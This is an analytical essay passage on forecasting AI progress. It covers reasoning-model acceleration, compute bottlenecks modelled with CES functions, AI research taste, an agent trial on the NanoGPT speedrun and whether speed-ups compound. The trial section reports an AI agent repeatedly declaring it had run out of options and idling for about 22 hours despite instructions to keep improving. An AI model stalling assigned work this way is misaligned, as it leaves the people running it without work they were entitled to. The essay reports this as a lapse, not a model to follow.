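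Equal multiples of the time horizon may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared how long 228 tasks took people with how hard they were for 26 AI models. Between about two and 30 minutes, tasks that took people longer were hardly any harder for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models had passed 30 minutes by March 2025. If Fithian is right, easy doublings made the older trend look faster than it was. The acceleration since then would therefore be larger than the doubling times suggest, though this wouldn't show what caused it.

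### The acceleration that reasoning models caused

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI progress had accelerated. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, from a straight line to one that shoots up to infinity, and checked how well each predicted the next six months. It then added one observation and repeated the process. On the ECI, on time horizons and on an index of mathematics benchmarks, the best forecasts came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved faster. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the test is better evidence that progress sped up than of exactly how it did.

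The fourth measure was an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. A single straight line predicted it best. Companies haven't aimed their recent reinforcement learning at that sort of task, which may be why progress there didn't speed up. But the WeirdML data covered only about a year before reasoning models came out, so Epoch AI could easily have missed a change.

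Epoch AI also estimates that the best ECI score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. But when it looked for a single date at which each trend changed, it found that growth in the ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, and growth in time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. Other changes happened around the same time, including more reinforcement learning in general and more computing power used for each answer.

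The two measures may also not be independent. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the 2024 acceleration in both could be a shared artefact, because people choose benchmarks in response to what current models can do. Capability also has no natural unit, so a straight line on one scale can be a curve on another. This is a good reason not to take a ratio such as 1.9 too literally, but it is less convincing as an explanation for the whole acceleration, since reasoning models could do things, especially in mathematics, that earlier models plainly couldn't.

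If the acceleration was real, AI-assisted research can't have been the main cause. Going from 6 points a year to 14 multiplies the pace by about 2.3. If methods supply half of growth, then by Greenblatt's formula AI alone would have had to make researchers more than ten times as productive. In METR's early 2025 trial, AI slowed experienced developers down. The pace more than doubled because people found a better way to train models.

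So a doubling in the rate of progress isn't in itself a sign that AI is doing the research. About four years of data contain one such doubling, which is too few to estimate how often they happen, but a second one without much help from AI wouldn't be very surprising.

The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread still active in late 2026, that model improvement has sped up once at OpenAI and once at Anthropic, by about a factor of two each time. OpenAI's speedup came in 2024 and put it in the lead, which steepened the trend for the whole industry. Anthropic's came in late 2025 and is visible in both the public ECI and the AECI. If reasoning models had doubled the pace of the whole field and AI-assisted research had then doubled it again, the best models would now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, and they aren't. Anthropic may simply have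 benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI did.

Some evidence from the spring fits this. When Mythos Preview came out, Todd noted that it was well above Anthropic's own trend, but that an outside attempt to put it on the same scale as OpenAI's and Google's models found it about where expected. Todd thought that chance, Anthropic catching up with its competitors or an unusually large training run explained the jump better than help from AI did. METR has since ruled out faster growth in training compute, but catching up remains a possible explanation.

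Anthropic was already getting large gains outside pretraining before late 2025, which counts against nostalgebraist's explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored ten points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at almost the same loss. That is a rate of about 15 points a year, equal to Anthropic's entire earlier trend. Training on a much larger scale could still have come later and added more.

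Pretraining loss provides a better test, because reinforcement learning can't lower it. If Anthropic's loss did start falling faster in 2026, late reasoning training can't be the whole explanation, and something must also have sped up its pretraining research. AI is an obvious candidate, because it had taken over so much of the company's work by August. But METR finds the change in Anthropic's loss less clear than the change in OpenAI's, and it could disappear when a few more models are added to the data.

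## Computing power for experiments as a limit

If AI did speed up Anthropic's pretraining research in 2026, the company must have had enough chips to test the extra ideas, but laboratories may not always have enough. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes compute bottlenecks as the best objection to the idea that AI could cause an explosion in capabilities through better software alone. For ordinary forecasts, the important question is how much of AI's help a shortage of chips would cancel.

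### Why faster researchers still have to wait

To find out whether a new training method works, researchers usually train one model with it and one without, and compare them. AI can write the code for the test much faster than a person, but that doesn't make the chips run faster. O'Shei (2026) argues in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* that a team that can write scripts and fix failures in hours instead of days still needs cluster time, power and clean data. The limit on research speed then shifts from programming to hardware.

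Some of the delay comes from having to run experiments in sequence. Suppose a project needs six experiments, each designed using the results of the last, and each takes a week to prepare and a week to run. The project takes 12 weeks, and it would still take six if AI made the preparation instantaneous. More chips would let the laboratory run other projects at the same time, but they would shorten this one only if each run could be spread over more chips, which works only up to a point. The largest training runs last three or four months by outside estimates, so a laboratory can learn from at most three or four of them in sequence each year, however many AI researchers it has.

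Laboratories avoid most of this waiting by testing ideas on small models. This works well if methods help small and large models equally, but some important ones don't.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for an earlier estimate that better methods made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They changed one component of a small model at a time and measured how much compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most changes improved efficiency less than twofold. Together, the changes improved it 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying their separate gains.

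The biggest gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older design, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending this widening gap to the training runs of 2023 gives a 352-fold gain. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data adds a further 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

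Small tests can also mislead researchers. The Kaplan scaling rule of 2020 recommended less training data than the Chinchilla rule of 2022. The two rules work about equally well at the scales the 2020 tests covered, but the Kaplan rule wastes more and more compute at larger scales.

A laboratory could make the same mistake when choosing between methods. Suppose method A makes training 1.5 times as efficient at every scale. Method B makes it only 1.2 times as efficient in a small test, but that factor grows by half with every tenfold increase in compute. In a run 1,000 times as large, B would make training about four times as efficient, but a team that tested only small models would keep A and drop B. Testing at several sizes could reveal B's advantage, but it takes more compute, and random differences between runs can hide a small gain.

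The historical evidence is limited. Gundlach and colleagues trained models of at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated to far larger ones, and their total is still a factor of 6.5 below the estimate they set out to explain. Their analysis also stops at 2023, before reasoning models. AI researchers knew that compute was growing quickly, so they had reason to look for methods that work well at large scale. If chips became scarce, they might look harder for improvements they can find with small tests.

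### The ceiling on faster research

The CES function shows how much a shortage of experiment compute could matter. With Greenblatt's weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, the software speed-up is

$$S = \left[0.55 L^{\rho} + 0.45 C^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

*L* is again the researcher uplift, and *C* is experiment compute relative to its usual growth. When *σ* is below 1, *ρ* is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as *L* grows. With unlimited labour only the compute term remains:

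$$S_{\max} = C \times \left(\frac{1}{0.45}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

If experiment compute grows as usual, *C* is 1. When *σ* is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the ceiling is 1/0.45, or about 2.2. When *σ* is 0.8, the exponent is 4 and the ceiling is about 24. When *σ* is 1 or more, there is no ceiling.

| *σ* | Uplift of 4 | Uplift of 10 | Uplift of 100 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
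| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.8 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 6.6 | 24 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 13 | No limit |
| 2 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 35 | No limit |

As in the earlier example, *σ* matters little when uplift is low and enormously when it is high. The ceiling of 24 matters less than it seems to, because even with an uplift of 100 the result is far below it. The ceilings also depend on the weight on compute. They would be 3.3 and 123 with a weight of 0.3, and 1.4 and 4.2 with a weight of 0.7.

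Even with the low ceiling, a forecast could be badly wrong. If methods account for half of progress, a 2.2-fold software speed-up makes overall progress 1.6 times as fast, and a milestone 24 months away on the old trend arrives in about 15. A shortage of experiment compute is therefore a much better argument against an intelligence explosion than against the claim that forecasts underpredict progress.

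METR's assessment is also some evidence against a *σ* as low as 0.5. METR estimated that AI alone had made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, slightly more than unlimited labour could achieve in that case. If methods supply two-thirds of growth, 1.7 is possible, but only with an uplift of about 15. So either *σ* is higher, or METR overestimated AI's contribution, or Anthropic's experiment compute grew faster than usual, as Tadepalli argues. The ceiling rises in proportion to compute, so twice the usual amount would raise it from 2.2 to 4.4.

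### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure *σ* from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Over the decade they studied, compute became much cheaper relative to staff. If the two are good substitutes, companies should have shifted heavily towards compute. Their main equation is

$$\ln\left(\frac{K}{H}\right) = \sigma \ln\left(\frac{w}{r}\right) + \text{constant}$$

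where *K* is research compute, *H* is the number of staff, *w* is the wage and *r* is the price of compute. This gave a *σ* of 2.58, which means that a tenfold fall in the price of compute relative to wages went with a 380-fold rise in compute per person. On that estimate, labour and compute replace each other easily and there is no ceiling.

The equation treats a unit of compute as equally useful in every year. But the largest models keep growing, and researchers would learn little about a 2024 model from an experiment that was close to full scale in 2016. So Whitfill and Wu also measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run. Counted this way, experiments became more expensive relative to staff, because models grew faster than compute got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that extra staff couldn't replace experiments.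 With this measure, Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If *σ* is zero, faster researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the figures for research compute are mostly guesswork. Whitfill and Wu took the ratio from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. This weakens the near-frontier estimate most, because it keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

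The estimate of 2.58 is also fragile. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating compute prices. A value of 0.89 implies a ceiling on the software speed-up, but the ceiling is in the hundreds. At an uplift of 10, the speed-up would be 3.3, close to the 3.5 for a *σ* of 1. Companies may also have bought so much compute simply because larger models worked better. If that was the main reason, their purchases are weak evidence about whether chips can replace people.

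Theoretical work since then has mostly left the question open. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that experiment compute could be a strong complement to labour, but leaves that possibility out of its model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes experiment compute as one of several possible bottlenecks. Forecasters who need a value for *σ* still have to choose one largely by judgement. For the next year or so, a range from 0.5 to 1 seems more reasonable than either of Whitfill and Wu's main results.

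### Getting more from the same chips

A fixed number of chips doesn't mean a fixed number of useful experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's near-frontier version, the number of experiments is

$$E = x \times \frac{\text{research compute}}{\text{training compute}}$$

where *x* reflects how small a test can be and still show what would happen at full scale. If researchers can rely on runs a thousandth of the size, *x* is 1,000. Whitfill and Wu hold *x* constant, but AI might raise it, for example by finding better ways to predict large runs from small ones. Doubling *x* would double the number of experiments with no new chips, which would help even if *σ* were zero. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule suggest that this gets hardest for the methods that matter most.

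AI can also make better use of each run. If a third of runs produce nothing because of bugs, and AI catches those bugs beforehand, the same chips yield 50% more useful results. Stopping hopeless runs early would save more computing power, and so would choosing better experiments, if AI can judge which ones are better.

A company can also move chips from customers to researchers. Suppose experiments use 20% of its chips and customers use 50%. Moving a fifth of the customers' chips to experiments would increase experiment compute by half and raise the ceiling at a *σ* of 0.5 from 2.2 to 3.3. But the company can't keep doing this, and it would lose revenue that could have paid for more chips.

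AI systems that do research also need chips, which works against the speedup they provide. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), AI-driven research took about 12% of Anthropic's research and development compute in one week of July. If that share tripled while the total stayed the same, all other research and development would have 27% less compute.

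Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, and Barlark relays that this included experiment compute. This finding and the Anthropic researcher's description of being held back only by ideas and compute can both be true if researchers always want more chips and the company keeps supplying them, which is how Tadepalli interprets the finding. In that case, the finding shows that METR expected Anthropic to have enough compute for another year, for reasons that Anthropic redacted, but not that labour can replace compute.

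### How fast the supply of chips is growing

The world's stock of AI chips is growing quickly, though more slowly than compute spending at Anthropic and OpenAI, which You estimates is growing fourfold and threefold a year, respectively. In a November 2026 analysis published by Epoch AI, Jason Li found that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold. If experiments depend mainly on raw computing power, the number of AI agents that can be run is growing faster than the computing power available to test their ideas.

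The leading companies' compute can grow faster than the world total for a while because they started with a modest share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half. If they had 40% and the world total kept growing 2.6-fold a year, they would be using all of it in a little over two years if their compute grew fourfold a year, or in more than six if it grew threefold. Their growth would have to slow towards the world rate before then.

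The table shows how slow compute growth would have to be to cancel AI's help and return overall progress to its old pace. It uses Greenblatt's Cobb-Douglas formula and the growth rates from the later check of Bio Anchors, which are 3.6-fold a year for computing power and threefold a year for methods.

| Researcher uplift | If only training compute slows | If experiment compute slows too, after one year |
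|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 2.6x a year | 3.0x a year |
| 2.5 | 1.8x a year | 2.4x a year |
| 4 | Almost no growth | 1.9x a year |

If uplift is 2.5, as Kwa estimates, a year in which total compute grew only 2.4-fold would cancel the gain. That is slightly slower than the world's capacity has been growing. The shortage of experiment compute also builds up, so after two slow years, even growth of 2.7-fold a year would cancel an uplift of 2.5, though uplift would probably have risen by then.

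The table may understate the damage. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes that methods improve according to

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

where *A* is the quality of methods and *E* is experiment compute. In this equation *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and *λ* measures how much extra experiment compute helps. For *A* to keep growing at a steady rate, that rate must be *λ*/*β* times the growth rate of *E*. Halving the growth rate of experiment compute would therefore eventually halve the rate at which methods improve. This is a pessimistic case, because the model gives AI labour no role. Slower growth in training compute would also reduce the gain from methods that work best at large scale.

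A shortage of money could cause such a slowdown. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) points out that the largest companies are planning infrastructure that costs tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than their current profits. Based on Anthropic's expansion, it concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But that depends on investors, who can change their minds much faster than a company can build a data centre.

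Local opposition to data centres would have to be very effective to cancel AI's help by itself. A company that planned to expand its compute 3.6-fold in a year and managed only 2.4-fold would have lost nearly half of the capacity it meant to add. A company can often build elsewhere when one town refuses, though moving takes time and other sites may lack power. Chip supply also limits compute. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025 were advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. As long as chips are scarcer than sites, losing some sites mainly affects where the chips run.

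Either problem would also take time to affect research. Chips already in use would keep running, and a data centre that loses its funding or permit today might not have opened for another year or more. A forecast for 2027 therefore depends mostly on capacity that companies have already built or started building. Whether investors and local communities let the expansion continue matters much more for a 2029 forecast.

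## Whether AI can judge which research is worth doing

When chips are scarce, progress depends on which experiments a laboratory runs as well as how many. Skill at choosing experiments is called research taste. AI already does much of the coding at the leading companies, but most of the evidence suggests its taste is still worse than that of good researchers.

Research taste starts with choosing problems whose solutions would matter and designing experiments that could change someone's mind. If a researcher is 95% sure of an experiment's result, it yields on average less than a third as much information, in the mathematical sense, as one with even odds. Researchers then have to interpret ambiguous results, for example by working out whether a small gain is real or just luck. They also need to know when to give up, since continuing too long wastes computing power, but they may abandon a good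 idea if they stop too early.

Toner and colleagues divide AI research into the work of scientists and engineers. Scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide who gets computing power, so they make most of the judgments about which research is worth doing. Judging by the July 2025 workshop on which this division is based, AI seemed most useful for engineering. One researcher there said that AI could do hours of work in 30 minutes on well-chosen tasks, but a person still had to choose the tasks.

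### What better choices are worth

Suppose 5% of a laboratory's ideas would work, and it has enough chips to test 100 of them. If it picks at random, about five tests succeed. Having AI produce four times as many ideas doesn't raise that number, because the laboratory can still test only 100.

Now suppose someone screens the ideas first, and approves 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. The share of approved ideas that work is

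$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.05}{0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.95} \approx 0.17$$

With the screen, 100 tests produce about 17 successes instead of five. The laboratory needs some 435 ideas to find 100 that pass, so being able to generate many ideas becomes valuable once someone can pick out the promising ones. Human researchers already screen their ideas, so AI has to screen better than they do or help them screen more. If AI took over the screening and did no better than chance, 100 tests would again produce five successes, however quickly AI wrote the code.

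In Greenblatt's formula, making each experiment 3.5 times as productive has the same effect as multiplying experiment compute by 3.5. This speeds up software progress by nearly 1.8 times, even if researchers work no faster. If labour and compute are strong complements (*σ* = 0.5), it raises the ceiling on the speed-up from 2.2 times to nearly 8 times. With unlimited chips, the laboratory could test everything, and taste would matter much less.

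AI that can't judge which research is worth doing can still speed up research a good deal. Suppose that this judgement took a fifth of researchers' time before AI, that nothing can replace it, and that AI makes all the other work instantaneous. Researcher uplift then reaches 5. If experiment compute grows as usual and better methods account for half of progress, overall progress becomes 1.7 times as fast, and a milestone 24 months away arrives in 14. If judgement took half the time, the uplift could only reach 2, and the milestone would arrive in about 19 months.

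METR's assessment implies the same figure, 1.7, for AI's effect at Anthropic. So AI could have had that effect without any research taste, but only if it had taken over nearly all the other work, which it hadn't.

### Tests of judgement

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues gave models tasks that no program can grade. In one, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored these and, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

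The first task is close to real research, since designing evaluations is METR's job and part of what scientists at AI companies do. The second tests whether a model can tell a good argument from a bad one without an answer key. It looks remote from AI development, but researchers make this kind of judgment whenever a colleague proposes an explanation for a strange result. METR (2026) had also used a collection of rated conceptual arguments in September, when testing whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic.

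Models are getting better at designing evaluations. METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", a year after rating models "clearly below the bar". Faisal (2026) points out in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that a promising design is not necessarily usable. A design that is almost good enough saves METR no work, so the number of usable designs can stay at zero while quality steadily improves, and could then rise quickly. But Faisal also notes that METR had few judgement tasks, which makes it hard to predict how fast models will improve at them. Designing an evaluation that METR would adopt is also a demanding test that many capable people would probably fail.

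In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic attributed the acceleration it saw to engineering execution, not research judgement. Only four of the 18 staff surveyed for the card thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher, even after three months of work on the software and instructions around it. In trials in 2026, Greenblatt also found AI poor at coming up with research ideas and choosing experiments.

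OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028, which presumably would differ from the intern mostly in being able to judge which research is worth doing.

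### Why training favours checkable work

The usual explanation for AI's weak judgement is that reinforcement learning needs some way to score each attempt. Tests can often score a programming attempt within minutes, so a company can collect an enormous number of scored attempts. Newsroom America cites choosing a new research direction as an example of work where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

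A research direction may take six months to pay off, so a model learning to choose directions could get only two rounds of feedback a year. That feedback is also unreliable, because a good idea can fail through bad execution. Running many projects at once would give more results per round, but every project needs chips.

The same difficulty affects how people measure AI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program must be able to mark them. Companies therefore train models on the kind of work that benchmarks test, and scores can rise much faster than the ability to do messier work.

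One way companies get around the problem is to have a second model do the scoring. Toner and colleagues report that AI companies already do this at massive scale, for instance to filter training data and grade solutions. But a model trained this way learns to produce whatever the second model scores highly, so if current models are poor at rating arguments, training on their scores will teach judgement poorly.

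A large laboratory could also turn part of research taste into a prediction problem. It has records of many thousands of past experiments, so it could show a model the plan for each one, hide the result and reward the model for predicting it. This would give quick, reliable scores without new training runs. But the model would learn most about the kinds of experiment people have already tried, which may not help much with unfamiliar ideas.

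How easily work can be checked also doesn't fully explain how well agents do it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded without human help on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve finished models. Both are engineering, and serving code is fairly easy to test for correctness and speed. So an agent's difficulty with a task isn't in itself a sign that the task needs taste.

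### The NanoGPT speedrun

AI's research choices can be examined more closely in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of loss as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, the record on eight chips fell from 45 minutes to under a minute and a half. Some of the methods matter beyond the contest. Muon, an optimizer (the rule for adjusting a model's internal numbers during training), was invented there and later used to train far larger models, including Kimi K2.

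In about a year, AI has gone from trying to reproduce old records for fast language-model training to helping set new ones. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Miller and colleagues, 2025) gave agents the code for one record and asked them to reproduce the next. The agents struggled, even with detailed hints. By March 2026, AI systems shared credit with people for four official records. One of these systems, Station, found that the compiled code had been silently ignoring a setting, a problem people had missed for months.

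In the most informative trial, held in the spring, the company Prime Intellect had two agents work on a version of the contest for about two weeks. One ran on GPT-5.5 and the other on Claude Opus 4.7. They could change the optimizer and related settings, and aimed to reach the target loss in as few training steps as possible. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that they made about 10,000 runs, using around 14,000 chip-hours. The Claude agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990.

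That is an improvement of 2%, and much of it relied on ideas that people had published during the contest. In one phase, Prime Intellect required every idea to be new instead of a recombination of known ones. The agents produced plenty of ideas, and Prime Intellect thought their range was quite good, but none beat the baseline.

The logs also show lapses in research taste. The agents didn't always retune the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment is, when they tried a new optimizer. An optimizer that works best at half the usual learning rate will look bad at the usual rate, so the agents may have discarded some good ideas. The GPT-5.5 agent also sometimes stopped runs before the learning rate had finished decreasing. Loss often falls faster in that last phase, so a method that is behind in the middle of a run can still finish ahead.

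Both agents were also much more inclined to add components than to remove them. A thorough round of pruning and retuning took out harmful components, which cut about 20 steps from the Claude agent's result, a third of its final lead over the human record.

Both agents misjudged when to stop. The Claude agent repeatedly declared that it had run out of options and waited for instructions, which left it idle for about 22 hours in the first session. The GPT-5.5 agent almost never stopped, but could spend hours adjusting the same few settings. People intervened about 100 times, mostly to check what the agents were doing. One early intervention that mattered was telling the agents to keep improving on each new record, which their instructions already said.

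Prime Intellect calls its experiments rough and considers them closer to a lower bound on what such agents could do. The models it used are also several generations behind the best ones of December 2026. Some of the lapses look easy to fix, for example by giving agents a checklist that includes retuning the learning rate and pruning regularly. The agents' failure to find any new idea that worked looks harder to fix, though two weeks is a short time to find one.

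The agents were able to set a record despite mediocre research taste because each run took only about 1.4 chip-hours and the contest had fixed the goal in advance. Real pretraining research has a similar goal of lowering loss, and much of it begins with small tests. But small tests can mislead, as the histories of the transformer and the Chinchilla rule show, so researchers need judgement to guess which gains will carry over to a large model.

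### Whether many attempts can replace taste

If each attempt at a problem has a probability *p* of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, 3,000 independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. A laboratory that can run thousands of agents may therefore not need any of them to be good at choosing research, provided it can recognise a success.

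Mathematics seems to support this. In 2026 AI proved several famous conjectures, including the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers and the Unique Games Conjecture about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem took about 10,000 agents 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). That is about a century of continuous work for one agent.

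These proofs are also evidence that AI can do more than search blindly. There are so many possible arguments that even 10,000 agents would fail without some sense of which ones are promising. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said the AI proof introduces a completely new construction. That is strong evidence against the idea that AI can only recombine what people have done.

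People may have supplied some of the direction in other cases. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, said he guided the approach until Claude got far ahead near the end. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI adopted its Navier–Stokes method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge, though OpenAI denies having seen that work.

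Success on these problems is harder to repeat in AI research. Mathematicians had already decided that the problems were worth solving, and making that judgment is a large part of research taste. A computer can also check a finished proof with near certainty and little computation, whereas testing a training method requires a training run, and the result depends partly on luck. Suppose one idea in a thousand works, and 1% of useless ideas look good by chance. Testing 3,000 ideas would turn up about three real improvements and 30 false ones.

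Luck is a smaller problem than scale, because retesting the 33 apparent winners takes little compute compared with the first round. Prime Intellect's 10,000 runs used 14,000 chip-hours. The same number of tests at a thousand times the scale would occupy about 1,600 chips for a year, which a leading laboratory could easily supply. At a million times the scale, they would occupy 1.6 million chips for a year, and each test would still be smaller than the largest training runs. Many attempts can therefore replace taste for methods that can be judged in small or medium-sized tests, but not for those that need something close to a full run.

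Attempts by copies of one model are also not independent, because the copies share blind spots. Suppose a model cannot solve half of all problems and has a one in 500 chance per attempt of solving each of the others. Its average chance is still one in a thousand, but 3,000 attempts now solve only about half the problems, and a million more would hardly help. Every new idea in the speedrun trial failed, perhaps because the useful ideas lay in such a blind spot, but the result fits equally well with useful ideas simply being rare.

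### Whether the gap is widening

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but don't assume this would lead to superintelligence. They think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities.

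The gap widens if AI improves more slowly at open-ended work than at checkable work. Naam estimates the gap by comparing the tasks that employees at OpenAI and Google give their agents with estimates extrapolated from METR's time horizons. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal puts the companies' adjusted figures at 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google, and says the gap has roughly tripled since June.

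A 16-minute horizon greatly understates how useful the agents are. According to OpenAI estimates reported by EconoTimes, agents completed 35% of four- to eight-hour tasks without human help in October. Reliability seems to fall slowly as real tasks get longer, so an 80% threshold produces a very short horizon. Naam also discusses the objection that some real tasks are impossible as assigned. If 15% of them were, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Real tasks can also fail because of missing files or vague instructions, which have little to do with taste.

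The same estimates show that agents have quickly become better at real research work. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. They did better in October on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could do at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. At the pace METR measured on its own tasks, that length would have nearly quadrupled. The gap between the two kinds of task may have widened, but these figures are too coarse to show it.

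There is even less evidence about taste itself. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that models' failures on open-ended tasks were unsurprising and that a fuller understanding needs much more work. METR's ratings of evaluation design suggest rapid improvement over one year, but they cover only one kind of task. Mowshowitz stresses that METR saw no bottleneck ahead at Anthropic. If the company's researchers were close to being overwhelmed by decisions that AI couldn't help with, METR's interviews would probably have turned up some sign of it. But the researcher who felt short only of ideas and compute sounds as though they had handed the coding to AI and were still making the judgements themselves.

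How much the gap matters depends on the forecast. Pretraining loss and capability indices mostly reflect work that a computer can check, so AI with poor research taste could still improve them much faster than past trends predict. Taste matters much more for forecasting when AI will run the whole research process, and a forecast based on time horizons alone could easily give too early a date.

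## Whether the speed-up lasts, compounds or fades

Progress at Anthropic is now roughly twice as fast as it was, but a forecast for the end of 2028 depends on whether that pace holds steady, keeps rising as better models take over more of the research, or falls as good ideas become harder to find.

### Five paths over two years

Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, measures technological progress in years at the old, human-driven pace, and the same unit works for AI. Someone who extends the old trend for two years expects two years of progress. If the pace instead starts at twice the old one and doubles every year, the total is

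$$\int_0^2 2 \times 2^t \, dt = \frac{6}{\ln 2} \approx 8.7$$

The table compares two forecasters. One extends the old trend, while the other fits a line to only the latest, faster year and so expects four years of progress.

| What happens over two years | Years of progress | Error of the old trend | Error of the latest-year trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | 2 | None | 2 too high |
| One-time jump worth half a year | 2.5 | 0.5 too low | 1.5 too high |
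| Speed-up fades steadily from 2x to none | 3 | 1 too low | 1 too high |
| Pace stays at 2x | 4 | 2 too low | None |
| Pace starts at 2x and doubles yearly | 8.7 | 6.7 too low | 4.7 too low |

Any speed-up makes a forecast based on the earlier trend too low. A forecast that extends the latest year's pace is too low only if the pace keeps rising, and it is too high if the speed-up fades. Evidence that AI has accelerated research is therefore a reason to abandon the earlier trend, but not to forecast progress faster than the latest year's pace.

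A jump can also bring forward progress that would otherwise have come later. Claude Mythos Preview may have done this if, as Todd suspected, its gains came from an unusually large training run. The model cost about five times as much to use, so it was perhaps five times as large. If it also took five times the training compute, the increase equals about 15 months of growth at 3.6-fold a year. A company that can't repeat such an increase will progress more slowly than usual until the old trend catches up. METR found that training compute didn't grow faster, so this is unlikely to explain the whole acceleration, though it could still apply to a single model.

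Six months of new data probably won't show whether the speed-up is fading, steady or compounding. Starting from Anthropic's old rate of 15.5 points a year on its capability index, a fading speed-up would add about 14.5 points in six months, a steady one 15.5 and a compounding one 18.5. Mythos Preview alone was about five points above trend, which is more than the four-point spread between these projections. After a full year the gains would be 27, 31 and 45 points, so compounding should be obvious, but fading would still be hard to distinguish from a steady speed-up.

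### When each improvement speeds up the next

The easiest improvements tend to come first, and later ones take more work. But better methods also produce AI systems that are better at research, which find the next improvements faster. The balance depends on a number usually called *r*, which is how many times the efficiency of methods doubles each time the total research input to date doubles.

In the simplest case AI does all the research and there are always enough chips for experiments. When methods become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research input arrives twice as fast. But the next doubling of efficiency needs 2 to the power 1/*r* times as much input as the last one did. If *T* is the time a doubling takes, then

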